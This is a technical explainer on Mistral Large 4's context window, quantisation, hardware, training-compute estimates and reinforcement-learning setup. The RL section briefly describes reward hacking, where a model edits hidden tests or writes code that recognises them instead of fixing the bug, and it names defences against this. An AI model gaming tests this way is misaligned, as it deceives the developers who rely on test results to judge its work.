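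Another explanation is that Mistral capped requests to its preview servers at half of what the model accepts, as companies often do to save memory. The two listings may well share a source at Mistral, so they are weak evidence about the model itself. The limit of 1,048,576 tokens seems right for the released weights.

A limit of this kind only describes what the software accepts, which can be far from the length a developer advertises. NVIDIA's settings for Small 4's architecture allow 1,048,576 positions, for example, but Mistral advertises a window of 256,000 tokens. According to vLLM's guide to Small 4, the model reaches its context length through YaRN with a scaling factor of 128. YaRN slows some of the rotations that represent position, so that distant tokens get angles similar to those used in training on shorter texts. The length before the extension was presumably 8,192 tokens (1,048,576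 divided by 128).

How well a model uses a long text has to be tested separately. The easiest test is to find one sentence hidden in a long document. Harder tests require combining facts from distant parts of the text or counting something across all of it, and models often do much worse on these as the text gets longer. Mistral's headline results for Large 4 cover coding, cybersecurity, office work, finance, law and images, but not long context, so it is unclear how good the model is at 500,000 tokens, let alone a million.

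Coding results don't fill this gap. Mistral charts its coding agent's token use in millions per task, but that total counts the same tokens repeatedly, because an agent resends the growing history of its work to the model at each step. A task that uses five million tokens in total may never have more than 100,000 in the context window at once.

For everyday work on code, Owen recommends searching for the relevant files and giving the model 128,000 to 200,000 tokens rather than everything. The exception is a question about the whole collection, such as finding every use of an outdated function. This is a practitioner's judgement about current models in general, but it is supported by the fact that a prompt of a million tokens requires about 25 times as many attention scores as one of 200,000.

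### Images in, text out

Large 4's vision encoder turns images into vectors the language model can process. It has 1.6 billion parameters, about 0.15% of the model's total. Large 3's encoder was bigger, so Mistral must have replaced or redesigned it.

An encoder of this type cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. The encoder's own transformer layers then process these vectors, with every patch able to attend to every other. A small additional network, the projector, converts the results to the vector length of the language model. The converted vectors join the text token vectors in the sequence, and the same attention blocks and experts process both.

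Small 4's encoder accepts images of up to 1,540 by 1,540 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A full-size image gives 110 patches per side, or 12,100 in total. If the encoder merges each square of four neighbouring patches, as some encoders do, 3,025 vectors would remain. Each would take as much cache as a text token, 70 kilobytes, for a total of about 210 megabytes. Large 4's image limits may be different.

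Mistral calls Large 4 "natively multimodal" in both of its announcements. The term has no fixed definition, but developers usually mean that the model learned from images and text together from an early stage of training. In the older approach, they trained a text model first and attached an image encoder afterwards. Both approaches can produce a model with the same components. Mistral does not say in the announcement when it introduced images into training or how many it used, so outsiders cannot easily check the description.

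Large 4 outputs only text, because its last layer computes scores only for entries in the text vocabulary. It can describe a photograph, write the code for a diagram, or give the coordinates of an object in a picture (visual grounding), but it cannot produce a photograph. The listed inputs are text and images, not audio or video. For Large 3, Mistral AI advised users to keep images close to square and to crop very wide or thin ones, which may be worth trying with Large 4 as well.

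### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, for most numbers. At that precision, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes. At 8 bits they take up 1.05 terabytes, and at 4 bits 0.53. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest value the smaller format can represent.

Mistral's main release uses FP8, an 8-bit format, and takes up 1.06 terabytes, according to the download page cited in Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). Others offer a 2.1-terabyte 16-bit version, but they converted it from the FP8 files, so it contains no additional information.

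Mistral also provides a smaller version in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Its four bits can only represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so NVFP4 divides the parameters into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale for each block and one more scale for the whole table. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02. A parameter of 0.047 then becomes 0.047 / 0.02 = 2.35, which rounds to 2 and is restored as 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

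The rounding error depends on the largest parameter in the block. If that were 1.2, the scale would be 0.2, and 0.047 would round to zero. Small blocks limit how many other parameters one large parameter can affect. The scales also take up some space, since 8 bits for every 16 parameters bring the average to 4.5 bits per parameter.

According to Digital Matters, Mistral applies NVFP4 only to the experts and keeps the other layers in FP8. This makes sense because the routed experts hold about 98% of the parameters, while every token depends on the other layers. At 4.5 bits each, the roughly 1,030 billion parameters in the routed experts take 579 gigabytes, and the remaining parameters add a little over 20. The total of about 600 gigabytes is close to the published size of 610.

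The size of another version confirms the number of expert parameters. That version takes up about 578 gigabytes and uses MXFP4, a similar format that has one scale for every 32 parameters and so averages 4.25 bits per parameter. If both versions treat the other layers alike, the 32-gigabyte difference between them comes from a quarter of a bit per expert parameter. This implies about 1,020 billion expert parameters, though the figure is approximate because the file sizes are rounded.

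Mistral reports no loss of accuracy from NVFP4 on the tests it lists for Large 4. In the *Mistral Small 4* collection on Hugging Face, however, it warns of lower performance on long context with that model's 4-bit version. Anyone who plans to give Large 4 very long documents should first compare its two versions on their own material.

Unsloth has compressed the model much further and measured the effect. It compared how often the most probable next token stays the same as in the original:

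| File size | Average bits per parameter | Same most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| 233 GB | 1.8 | 90.6% |
| 378 GB | 2.9 | 95.6% |
| 605 GB | 4.6 | 97.8% |
| 890 GB | 6.8 | 98.6% |

The smallest version, which Unsloth labels "1-bit", differs from the original model in its most likely next token about one time in eleven. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But a long program has many places where an error can occur, so 90.6% agreement does not mean that the model keeps 90.6% of its ability. Above about 600 gigabytes, larger versions are only slightly better.

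### The hardware to run it

Since even the idle experts have to be in fast memory, the practical unit is a server with eight GPUs. Digital Matters compares the memory of common servers with the configurations that the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, have checked:

| Eight GPUs of type | Total memory | Left after FP8 weights | Checked configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
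| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | FP8 on two servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | NVFP4 on one server |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,040 GB | FP8 on one server |
| AMD MI350X | 2,300 GB | 1,240 GB | FP8 on one server |

The FP8 weights fit on a server with eight H200 GPUs, but the remaining 68 gigabytes must also hold the running software and are too little for the cache of even one full-length conversation. Large 3 fits on such a server in FP8, so an organisation that bought one for that model needs a second to run Large 4 the same way.

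In practice, software does not use all of the memory, and Hugging Face's example sets the limit at 85%. At that limit, a B300 server has about 725 gigabytes left after loading the FP8 weights, enough for roughly six to ten conversations of a full million tokens, depending on the number of layers. A B200 server would have room for only one or two with FP8, or five to eight with NVFP4.

Most users need far less context. The same example limits each conversation to 131,072 tokens, an eighth of the maximum, and runs at most 16 at a time. At 70 kilobytes per token, the cache for 16 full-length conversations takes 147 gigabytes, or 18 per GPU when split evenly across the eight GPUs.

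Individuals can run the heavily compressed versions on a single machine. Unsloth recommends 256 to 270 gigabytes of memory for its smallest file, which a large Mac Studio can provide, and 630 gigabytes for a 4-bit version. The mixture-of-experts design speeds up generation because the computer reads only the active parameters for each token. At 1.8 bits per parameter, these take up about 11 gigabytes, so a machine that reads 800 gigabytes per second could generate at most about 70 tokens per second, and fewer in practice. Models of this class quickly reach the limits of office hardware. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes connecting two DGX Station workstations to run GLM-5.3.

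Renting a suitable server costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, and Digital Matters concludes that most organisations would pay less by using Mistral's own service.

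## The chips, time, power and computation of the training run

Training Large 4 took several hundred times as many GPUs as running it does. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres and served the preview from the same infrastructure. Training lasted about two months, according to press reports. According to Stanciuc, the company said it used about 10 megawatts of power.

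The duration is the least certain of these figures. Mistral's announcement doesn't include it, and *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the company had not specified it. Franzen, Stanciuc and CNBC (quoted in Slashdot's *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model*, 2026) all gave two months on the day of the preview, so the figure probably comes from a single press briefing. Without a start or end date, "two months" could mean 50 to 70 days.

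The figure also cannot cover all of the training, since reinforcement learning was still running on 6 October. Pre-training most likely took about two months, or less if the figure includes the reinforcement learning before the preview.

### Starting from random parameters

A developer can save much of the work of training from scratch by starting from an existing model. It can continue pre-training that model on new text, or remove parts of a large model and retrain the rest. It can also "upcycle" a dense model by copying its feed-forward block many times and training the copies until they become different experts.

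Mistral has built on an existing model before. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, a small model announced with Large 3, lists Mistral Small 3.1 as a model that Ministral 3 8B depends on. Mistral claims a "clear lineage from inception to release" for Large 4.

"From scratch" describes only the parameters. Some of the training text can still come from other models. The same summary lists synthetic data from Small 3.1, Medium 3 and internal Mistral models among the sources for Ministral 3 8B. Whether Large 4 also learned from such text is unknown, though training without it would be unusual in 2026. The design need not be new either, and Large 4 probably uses a form of attention that DeepSeek invented.

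The released files allow a partial test of whether Large 4 was trained from an existing model. Two models that start from different random parameters end up with essentially unrelated parameters, even if they learn from the same text, whereas a model trained from another usually remains measurably similar to it. Comparing Large 4's parameters with those of Large 3 or the open Chinese models could therefore reveal an undisclosed starting point, unless it was an unpublished model.

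Axios reported that Mistral had reworked its training setup, but what it reworked does not seem to be public. Mistral switched from H200 GPUs for Large 3 to Grace Blackwell GPUs for Large 4, which usually forces engineers to rewrite the programs that move data between chips. It also built new software for reinforcement learning. Mistral has not said whether it changed the number format or the way it selects data, and either could matter more than the chips.

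### 3,800 GPUs or 7,600

Deutscher describes each of the 3,800 units as an accelerator with two Blackwell graphics chips and one central processor. If so, Mistral would have used 7,600 GPUs and had twice the computing power.

Mistral counted the 3,800 Grace Blackwells as "GPUs", the unit it also used for Large 3's 3,000 H200s. Someone who hears only "3,800 Grace Blackwells" could reasonably think of superchips, because Nvidia sells the GB200 Grace Blackwell Superchip, which connects one Grace processor to two Blackwell GPUs. A full rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 36 superchips, with a total of 36 processors and 72 GPUs. The newer GB300 has the same layout with more memory.

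SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the power per GPU at 1.87 kilowatts, including a share of the processors, network and cooling. The GPU alone can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts. For the GB300, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kilowatts in total and 1.4 for the GPU. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* reports that Mistral plans 44 megawatts for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at a site near Paris, or 3.2 kilowatts each.

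| | 3,800 GPUs | 7,600 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW divided by the number of GPUs | 2.6 kW | 1.3 kW |
| Expected power with GB200 | 7.1 MW | 14.2 MW |
| Expected power with GB300 | 8.1 MW | 16.1 MW |
| Expected power at the Paris site's rate | 12.1 MW | 24.2 MW |

The reported 10 megawatts is in the middle of the expected range for 3,800 GPUs and below every estimate for 7,600. With 7,600, each GPU's share of the power would be barely more than a GB200 GPU can draw on its own, and less than a GB300 GPU can. This comparison isn't conclusive, because GPUs often run below their limits and nobody has said whether the 10 megawatts is a measured average or the capacity set aside for the run. But together with Mistral's wording, it makes 3,800 single GPUs much more likely than 7,600.

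Nvidia's own texts mix up these units. In one, Nvidia announced that the first phase of Mistral's computing platform would have 18,000 Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs. In another, it described the finished deployment as 18,000 "GB200 systems". If those were superchips, with two GPUs each, there would be 36,000 GPUs, which would need about 67 megawatts. VentureBeat gives only 40 megawatts for Mistral's existing facility south of Paris.

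It is not clear whether Mistral trained Large 4 on GB200 or GB300 racks. According to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, the GB200 racks arrived in July 2025 and the GB300 racks in December 2025, so Mistral had both in time. The difference does not affect the amount of computation, because both are equally fast at 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

### Estimating the computation

Mistral has not published the amount of computation, and Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it for many notable models, does not appear to have a figure for Large 4. It can be estimated from the hardware:

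computation = number of GPUs × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

NVIDIA lists 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack at 16-bit precision, which is 5 × 10^15 per GPU. That figure assumes a mode in which half of the numbers in a table are zero and the chip skips them. Training rarely uses this mode, so the relevant speed is half as high, or 2.5 × 10^15 per GPU, which is the figure SemiAnalysis lists for ordinary arithmetic.

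Sixty days have 5.18 million seconds. At full speed, the GPUs would have performed

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 5.18 × 10^6 = 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

No training run comes close to full speed, because GPUs wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Marin's run reached 21.5% utilisation. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours. That works out to about 35% of the 16-bit peak, although much of the run used faster 8-bit arithmetic. For Mistral, a range of 20 to 40% seems reasonable and gives a total of about 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

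The result can be converted into tokens. Predicting a token takes two operations per active parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, because the program has to compute how the error depends on each parameter and also on each number that entered the layer. That makes six operations per active parameter and token:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

With 49 billion active parameters, one token takes 2.94 × 10^11 operations in training. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

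| Assumptions | Computation (FLOP) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 20% of 16-bit peak | 1.0 × 10^25 | 34 |
| 60 days, 30% of 16-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^25 | 50 |
| 60 days, 40% of 16-bit peak | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67 |
| 45 days, 30% of 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^25 | 38 |
| 60 days, 25% of 8-bit peak | 2.5 × 10^25 | 84 |
| 60 days, 30% of 16-bit peak, 7,600 GPUs | 3.0 × 10^25 | 101 |

Training in 8 bits doubles the peak speed to 5 × 10^15 operations per second. It doesn't change the number of operations per token, so any gain allows more tokens or a shorter run. In practice the speedup is well below twofold, because some steps need higher precision and communication takes as long as before. Mistral's main release of Large 4 is in an 8-bit format, but this is weak evidence of 8-bit training, since a developer can also convert a 16-bit model at the end.

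The token counts in the table are somewhat too high because the formula leaves out the attention scores. With Large 3's attention dimensions and texts of 8,192 tokens, computing these scores adds about 21% to the computation. Including them lowers the estimate at 30% utilisation from 50 trillion tokens to about 42 trillion.

Even that would be a lot of text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Marin on 18 trillion, while Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its multilingual Qwen3 models in 2025. In its summary for Ministral 3 8B, Mistral only ticked the highest box on the form, "more than 10 trillions tokens". A run of 60 trillion tokens isn't impossible, especially if Mistral repeated good text or used a lot of synthetic text, but the lower half of the range looks more likely.

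If Mistral used only 18 trillion tokens of text, as Marin's developers did, Large 4 needed 5.3 × 10^24 operations for the parameters, or 11% of what the GPUs could have done in 60 days. That would be poor for a company with Mistral's experience, so either Mistral used more text or pre-training took only part of the two months.

The evidence supports only a range for the training run's total computation, roughly 0.7 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, most likely near 10^25.

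 That is also about where EU law sets its threshold for the most closely regulated models.

Whatever the exact number, the budget was large enough to train a model of this size from random parameters. A run of 34 trillion tokens would have given the average routed expert about 1.1 trillion, nearly three times as many as in Marin.

Reinforcement learning adds little to the total computation. Deutscher reports that the model's rollouts produced 33 billion tokens a day and that Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating that many tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 operations a day, and training on 16 billion of them takes about 5 × 10^21. Three weeks at this rate come to 1.7 × 10^23 operations, or between 1 and 2% of the pre-training estimate. Attention over long coding sessions could make this figure several times larger, but pre-training would still account for most of the computation.

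### Energy and cost

Running at ten megawatts for 60 days uses 14.4 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 4,000 European households use in a year. If the GPUs drew only the 7.1 megawatts that SemiAnalysis' rate for GB200 racks implies, the total would be about 10 gigawatt-hours. At 14.4 gigawatt-hours and 50 trillion tokens, training took about one joule per token.

The run took about 5.5 million GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 GPU costs $1.86 an hour for a very large owner and $4.00 to rent at retail, so the run would cost between $10 million and $22 million. With the GB300 rates of $2.31 and $5.00, the range is $13 million to $27 million. Mistral owns its machines but buys far fewer than the largest cloud companies, so its cost was probably within these ranges.

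These sums cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data, failed attempts and the smaller experiments that a developer needs before it commits thousands of GPUs to one design. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a minority of AI companies' spending on research computing.

### Splitting the model across racks

Large 4 needs 16.8 terabytes of memory during training, more than the 186 gigabytes usable on a GB200 GPU or the 13.4 terabytes in a whole rack. Developers combine several standard ways of dividing the work across GPUs, but Mistral has not described its own arrangement.

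In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model each process different text. After every step, the copies average their corrections so that they stay identical. If one copy of Large 4 took up two GB200 racks, or 144 GPUs, there would be room for 26 copies.

The corrections for one copy take up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 15 gigabytes for each of the 144 GPUs. To average them, each GPU sends roughly twice that amount, which takes about 0.6 seconds on a network card that moves 50 gigabytes per second. This is short compared with the six seconds or so that a step with 60 million tokens would take at 30% utilisation, and much of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are still computing.

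Pipeline parallelism divides the layers. One rack could hold the first half of the network and another the second half. Each token's vector then crosses between the racks only once on the way forward and once on the way back, which is very little traffic. The drawback is idle time, because the second rack has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first rack has to wait at the end. Developers therefore cut each batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is

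(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With two stages and eight pieces, the racks are idle for 11% of the time, and with 32 pieces for only 3%.

Expert parallelism needs by far the fastest connections. The 128 experts in a layer would fit on 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs, two on each, leaving eight for other work or as spares.

With Large 3's dimensions, the traffic to the experts and back is up to 6.7 megabytes per token in the forward pass and about the same again for the corrections. At 30% utilisation, each GPU would process about 2,550 tokens per second and so send about 34 gigabytes per second. Inside a rack, this would use less than 4% of the 900 gigabytes per second that Nvidia's NVLink connections carry from each GPU. Between GB200 racks, each GPU has only a network card with 50 gigabytes per second. The traffic would take up two thirds of that capacity, and would exceed it if Large 4's vectors are as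 wide as its vocabulary tables suggest.

Grace Blackwell suits a mixture of experts mainly because the experts can spread across the 72 GPUs in a rack without leaving the fast NVLink connections. An older server typically connects only eight GPUs by NVLink, so 128 experts must either share those eight, 16 on each, or spread across servers and use the slow network. The H200's NVLink is also slower, at 450 gigabytes per second per GPU in DataCrunch's comparison, half the speed of Grace Blackwell's.

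Nvidia projects that GB200 racks train a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the same number of H100 GPUs. The GB200's peak speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's, so the rest of the projected gain has to come from better connections and memory. The projection is for a cluster of about 32,800 GPUs, and a smaller one might gain less. Nvidia's tenfold gain for Large 3 on the same racks is for running the model, not training it.

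Using a few large experts also reduces the traffic. With the same vector length and number of layers, sending each token to four experts instead of eight halves the traffic, and making each expert twice as wide keeps the amount of arithmetic the same. Mistral may have chosen this design as much to suit the hardware as because of any finding about which experts learn best.

### Was the run modest?

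Franzen reports that Mistral argues it needed little hardware compared with the large American laboratories. Franzen points out that competitors do not publish their training computation in a uniform way, which makes the claim hard to check.

Large 4's cluster had a combined 16-bit peak speed 3.2 times that of the 3,000 H200 GPUs used for Large 3, each of which peaks at 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second. For the same number of tokens, Large 4 needs about 26% more computation than Large 3, so at equal utilisation the new cluster could finish in about 40% of the time the old one needed for Large 3. Mistral has not said how long Large 3 took to train, so the two runs' totals cannot be compared directly.

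| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | 2.5 × 10^24 | 23 billion active parameters, 18 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 to 2 × 10^25 | hardware, 60 days, 20 to 40% utilisation |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| Grok-3 | over 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |

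Among open models with published figures, Large 4 is at the high end for training computation, with three to six times as much as DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and the Chinese models that now compete with Large 4 may have taken much more computation.

Large 4's training run was small compared with the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at least five times the top of the range for Large 4. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It counts the original GPT-4, from 2023, among the models above the lower mark of 10^25 FLOP.

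The gap in training computation between Large 4 and the best American models may be narrower than the gap in hardware. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training computation had usually been too high. That figure is only an upper limit, so some of those models may have taken only a few times as much computation as Large 4.

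The largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, has about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. That is nearly a hundred times the power of Mistral's run. A laboratory with that much capacity can run many experiments at once and serve many more users, even if its final training runs are not a hundred times larger.

Mistral's claim is therefore fair as a statement about hardware, but it doesn't show that Mistral trains more efficiently. That would require comparing the models' quality relative to the computation used to train them. Mistral also used only some of the GPUs it had, since 3,800 is about a fifth of the 18,000 that Nvidia counts in the company's first deployment. Lample told CNBC that the models would improve further "as we scale up our training capacity".

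## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning took only a small part of the computation used to train Large 4, but the model's clearest reported improvement came after three more weeks of this training. Mistral has described the software and its scale only briefly and does not appear to have published the algorithm, so its earlier papers are the best guide.

### One coding task through the loop

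Suppose the task is to repair a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The prompt describes the bug and the tools the model may use. The training software starts a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the program, where the model can run commands without damaging anything outside.

The model writes its reasoning and then a command, such as one that lists the files. The software runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the text, and the model continues. The model might then open the file that handles dates, run the existing tests, change two lines and run the tests again. The rollout ends when the model submits its repair or reaches a limit on length or time.

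The software then runs tests on the repaired program and turns the result into a score. The model should not have access to these tests during the rollout. Otherwise training may reward it for editing the tests, or for writing code that recognises them, without fixing the bug, which researchers call reward hacking. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model almost the same size as Large 4, describes several layers of defence against reward hacking.

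Deutscher reports that Mistral's engineers assemble rollouts from a library of modules, including sandboxes, a web search engine, and tests that check the results.

Many office tasks have no such test. For these, Mistral has used a second language model as a judge. In *Ministral 3* (2026), its paper on a family of small models, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and scores it by the share it meets. It is unclear how much of Large 4's training relied on such judges.

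### From scores to new parameters

Mistral last documented its reinforcement learning method in full in *Magistral*, its June 2025 paper on its first reasoning models. It still used that method for the Ministral 3 models, published seven months later. Large 4's method may well differ, because the tasks in *Magistral* were mathematics and programming-contest problems that the model answered in one go, without tools.

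The recipe is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt in the wrong format scores 0. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct solution adds 0.9. A program counts as correct if it passes 20 randomly chosen tests, with four seconds for each. Very long answers lose up to 0.1, and an attempt gains 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language.

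Say the model makes four attempts at the calendar bug and one succeeds. Leaving out the small adjustments, the scores are 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.325. Subtracting the mean gives each attempt's advantage, which is 0.675 for the success and −0.225 for each failure. The program then divides the advantages by their standard deviation across a larger batch. If these four attempts were the whole batch, the results would be 1.73 and −0.58.

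Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, A. For each token, the program also computes a ratio:

ρ = (probability under the current parameters) / (probability when the model wrote it)

Training adjusts the parameters to increase this objective:

J = (1/N) × (sum over all tokens of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A))

N is the number of tokens in the group, and clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high. Mistral set ε_high between 0.26 and 0.28. With ε_high at 0.28, if a token in the successful attempt had a probability of 0.20, the objective provides an incentive to raise it only to about 0.256 based on that attempt. The lower limit similarly restricts the incentive to reduce the probability of tokens in failed attempts. Without the limits, a single lucky attempt could change the model greatly.

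The method gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so the line that fixes the date calculation gets as much as an unnecessary file listing. But over thousands of attempts, useful steps appear more often in the successful ones, so training makes them more likely.

Mistral made several changes to standard GRPO. It removed the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since the model drifted anyway and comparing the two required running a second copy. It also dropped every group of attempts that all received the same score, because their advantages are all zero. For the same reason, Mistral cut its mathematics collection from 699,000 problems to 38,000, mostly by removing problems that its models solved too easily or never solved.

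### Generating and training at the same time

Some rollouts take far longer than others. In the 2025 runs, the longest answers were up to five times as long as the shortest. Coding agents probably vary more, because one may finish after two commands while another waits for a slow test suite.

In one hypothetical example, four groups of GPUs, called generators, generate rollouts, and a separate group trains the model. A batch consists of four rollouts that take 2, 3, 5 and 10 minutes to generate, and training on the batch takes 4 minutes.

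In synchronous training, the generators start together and the trainers wait for the last rollout to finish. The generators then wait for the new parameters. One round takes 14 minutes, with 10 for generation and 4 for training. The generators are busy for 20 of their combined 56 minutes, or 36% of the time, and the trainers for 29%.

In asynchronous training, each generator starts the next task as soon as it finishes one. Rollouts take 5 minutes on average, so the four generators complete four every 5 minutes. The trainers can keep up with this rate and are busy 80% of the time. A batch now takes 5 minutes instead of 14, which is 2.8 times as fast.

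*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that asynchronous training ran 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training, and *COPC* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.7 times for a different method. Mistral used asynchronous training for Large 4 but has not said how much time it saved.

Mistral's 2025 system kept every unfinished rollout. Dropping the slow ones would have saved time, but the model would have learned mainly from tasks with short solutions. When the trainers completed an update, they sent the new parameters to the generators in under five seconds, and the generators used them to continue their unfinished rollouts. The start of a long rollout could therefore come from parameters several versions older than those used for the end.

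After a parameter update in the middle of a rollout, the key-value cache still holds results computed with the old parameters. Mistral kept the cache and found that recomputing it was unnecessary. Xiaomi's system instead rebuilds the cache of an interrupted rollout after each update, which takes extra computation but removes the inconsistency.

Using groups of attempts brings back some of the waiting, because a group's mean score is unknown until its last attempt ends. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by using one attempt per task, which requires another way to estimate the normal score.

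### Correcting or discarding outdated rollouts

In the timing example, the trainers complete two updates during a 10-minute rollout. The rollout's tokens come from an earlier version of the model, and the current version might generate different ones.

The ratio ρ corrects for part of this. If the old parameters gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current ones give it 0.05, the token counts half as much. Very large ratios could let a few tokens dominate an update. In Mistral's 2025 objective, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing once its ratio passes the upper limit. A newer alternative caps the token's weight but keeps learning from the token. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that this alternative gave clearly better final results than a loss with limits like Mistral's.

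Developers also limit how old a rollout may be. Mistral's 2025 system held finished rollouts in a queue of fixed size, so they could not pile up and age. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) sets the limit at two training steps, and Khatri and colleagues got their best results with eight. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes rejecting more rollouts as the queue fills up, in an order based on how outdated each one effectively is.

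Other researchers tolerate much older data. Shen and colleagues trained agents on rollouts 64 versions old, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) allowed a lag of 1,024 updates on a small coding model. These limits can't be compared directly because an update in one system may use a hundred times as many tokens as in another.

A second source of error remains even when the generators and trainers have identical parameters. They run different programs, which round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In a mixture of experts, a tiny difference in a router score can also send a token to a different expert. To prevent this, Xiaomi records which experts the generators used and uses the same ones in training. It also freezes the router, so reinforcement learning changes the experts but not how tokens are assigned to them. Mistral had to solve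 the same problem somehow for Large 4.

### 33 billion tokens a day

According to Mistral, its software can run tens of thousands of rollouts in parallel. Deutscher reported this figure and the 33 billion tokens per day on the day of the preview, so both describe the training before it. The rate may have changed in the three weeks that followed.

The daily total works out to about 380,000 tokens per second. With 30,000 rollouts running at once, each would grow by about 13 tokens per second on average, including time spent waiting for tools. The rollouts in Xiaomi's training averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If Large 4's rollouts averaged 130,000 tokens, it would have completed about 250,000 a day, and each would have taken nearly three hours on average.

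Mistral trained on just under half of these 33 billion tokens and may have had good reasons to exclude the rest. Some rollouts were probably too old, and others belonged to groups in which every attempt got the same score, which provides no training signal. For tasks that the model solves 95% of the time, all 16 attempts will succeed in 44% of groups. If the total includes text returned by tools, Mistral would also exclude that text, since the model did not write it.

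Generation and training together take about 8 × 10^21 operations a day, counting only the work of the active parameters. That is about 1% of the 8.2 × 10^23 operations the 3,800 GPUs could perform daily at their 16-bit peak. Pre-training probably reached 20 to 40% of that peak.

Part of the gap comes from work that this count leaves out. A coding agent reads more than it writes. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, has seen up to four tokens of context processed for every token generated. Attention over long texts adds more computation.

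| What the count includes | Operations per day | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and training, active parameters only | 0.8 × 10^22 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus four tokens read for each one generated | 2.1 × 10^22 | 2.5% |
| The same, plus attention to 50,000 earlier tokens on average | 7.4 × 10^22 | 9% |

The last row uses Large 3's attention dimensions and is close to an upper limit, because a well-run system avoids much of the reading. For example, attempts at the same task start with the same prompt, and NVIDIA (2026) describes software that sends them to GPUs that have already cached the results for that prompt. For 16 attempts with a shared prompt of 20,000 tokens, the system processes 20,000 prompt tokens instead of 320,000.

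Memory speed explains much of the rest. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the parameters used for that token from memory, which a GB200 does at about 8 terabytes per second. At 8 bits per parameter, the GPU can do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read an expert once. Since each expert in Large 4 processes one token in 32, a copy of the model would have to work on about 10,000 rollouts at once to keep the arithmetic units busy. If Mistral spread 30,000 rollouts over 50 copies, one per rack, each expert would process about 19 tokens at a time, and the GPUs would reach about 6% of their peak at best.

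Waiting for tools lowers the figure further. While a test suite runs, the GPU does no arithmetic for the rollout, but the rollout's cache usually stays in memory. At 70 kilobytes per token, the cache for a 100,000-token rollout takes up 7 gigabytes, which limits how many other rollouts the GPU can work on in the meantime.

Mistral may also have used only part of the cluster. If the GPUs reached 5% of peak in generation and 25% in training, about 400 of them could have done the work in the table's first row. The work in the last row would have taken about 2,200, assuming reading also reached 25%. Mistral served the preview from the same infrastructure, so some GPUs were busy with users by then. The published figures are compatible with Mistral using anything from a tenth of the cluster to most of it.

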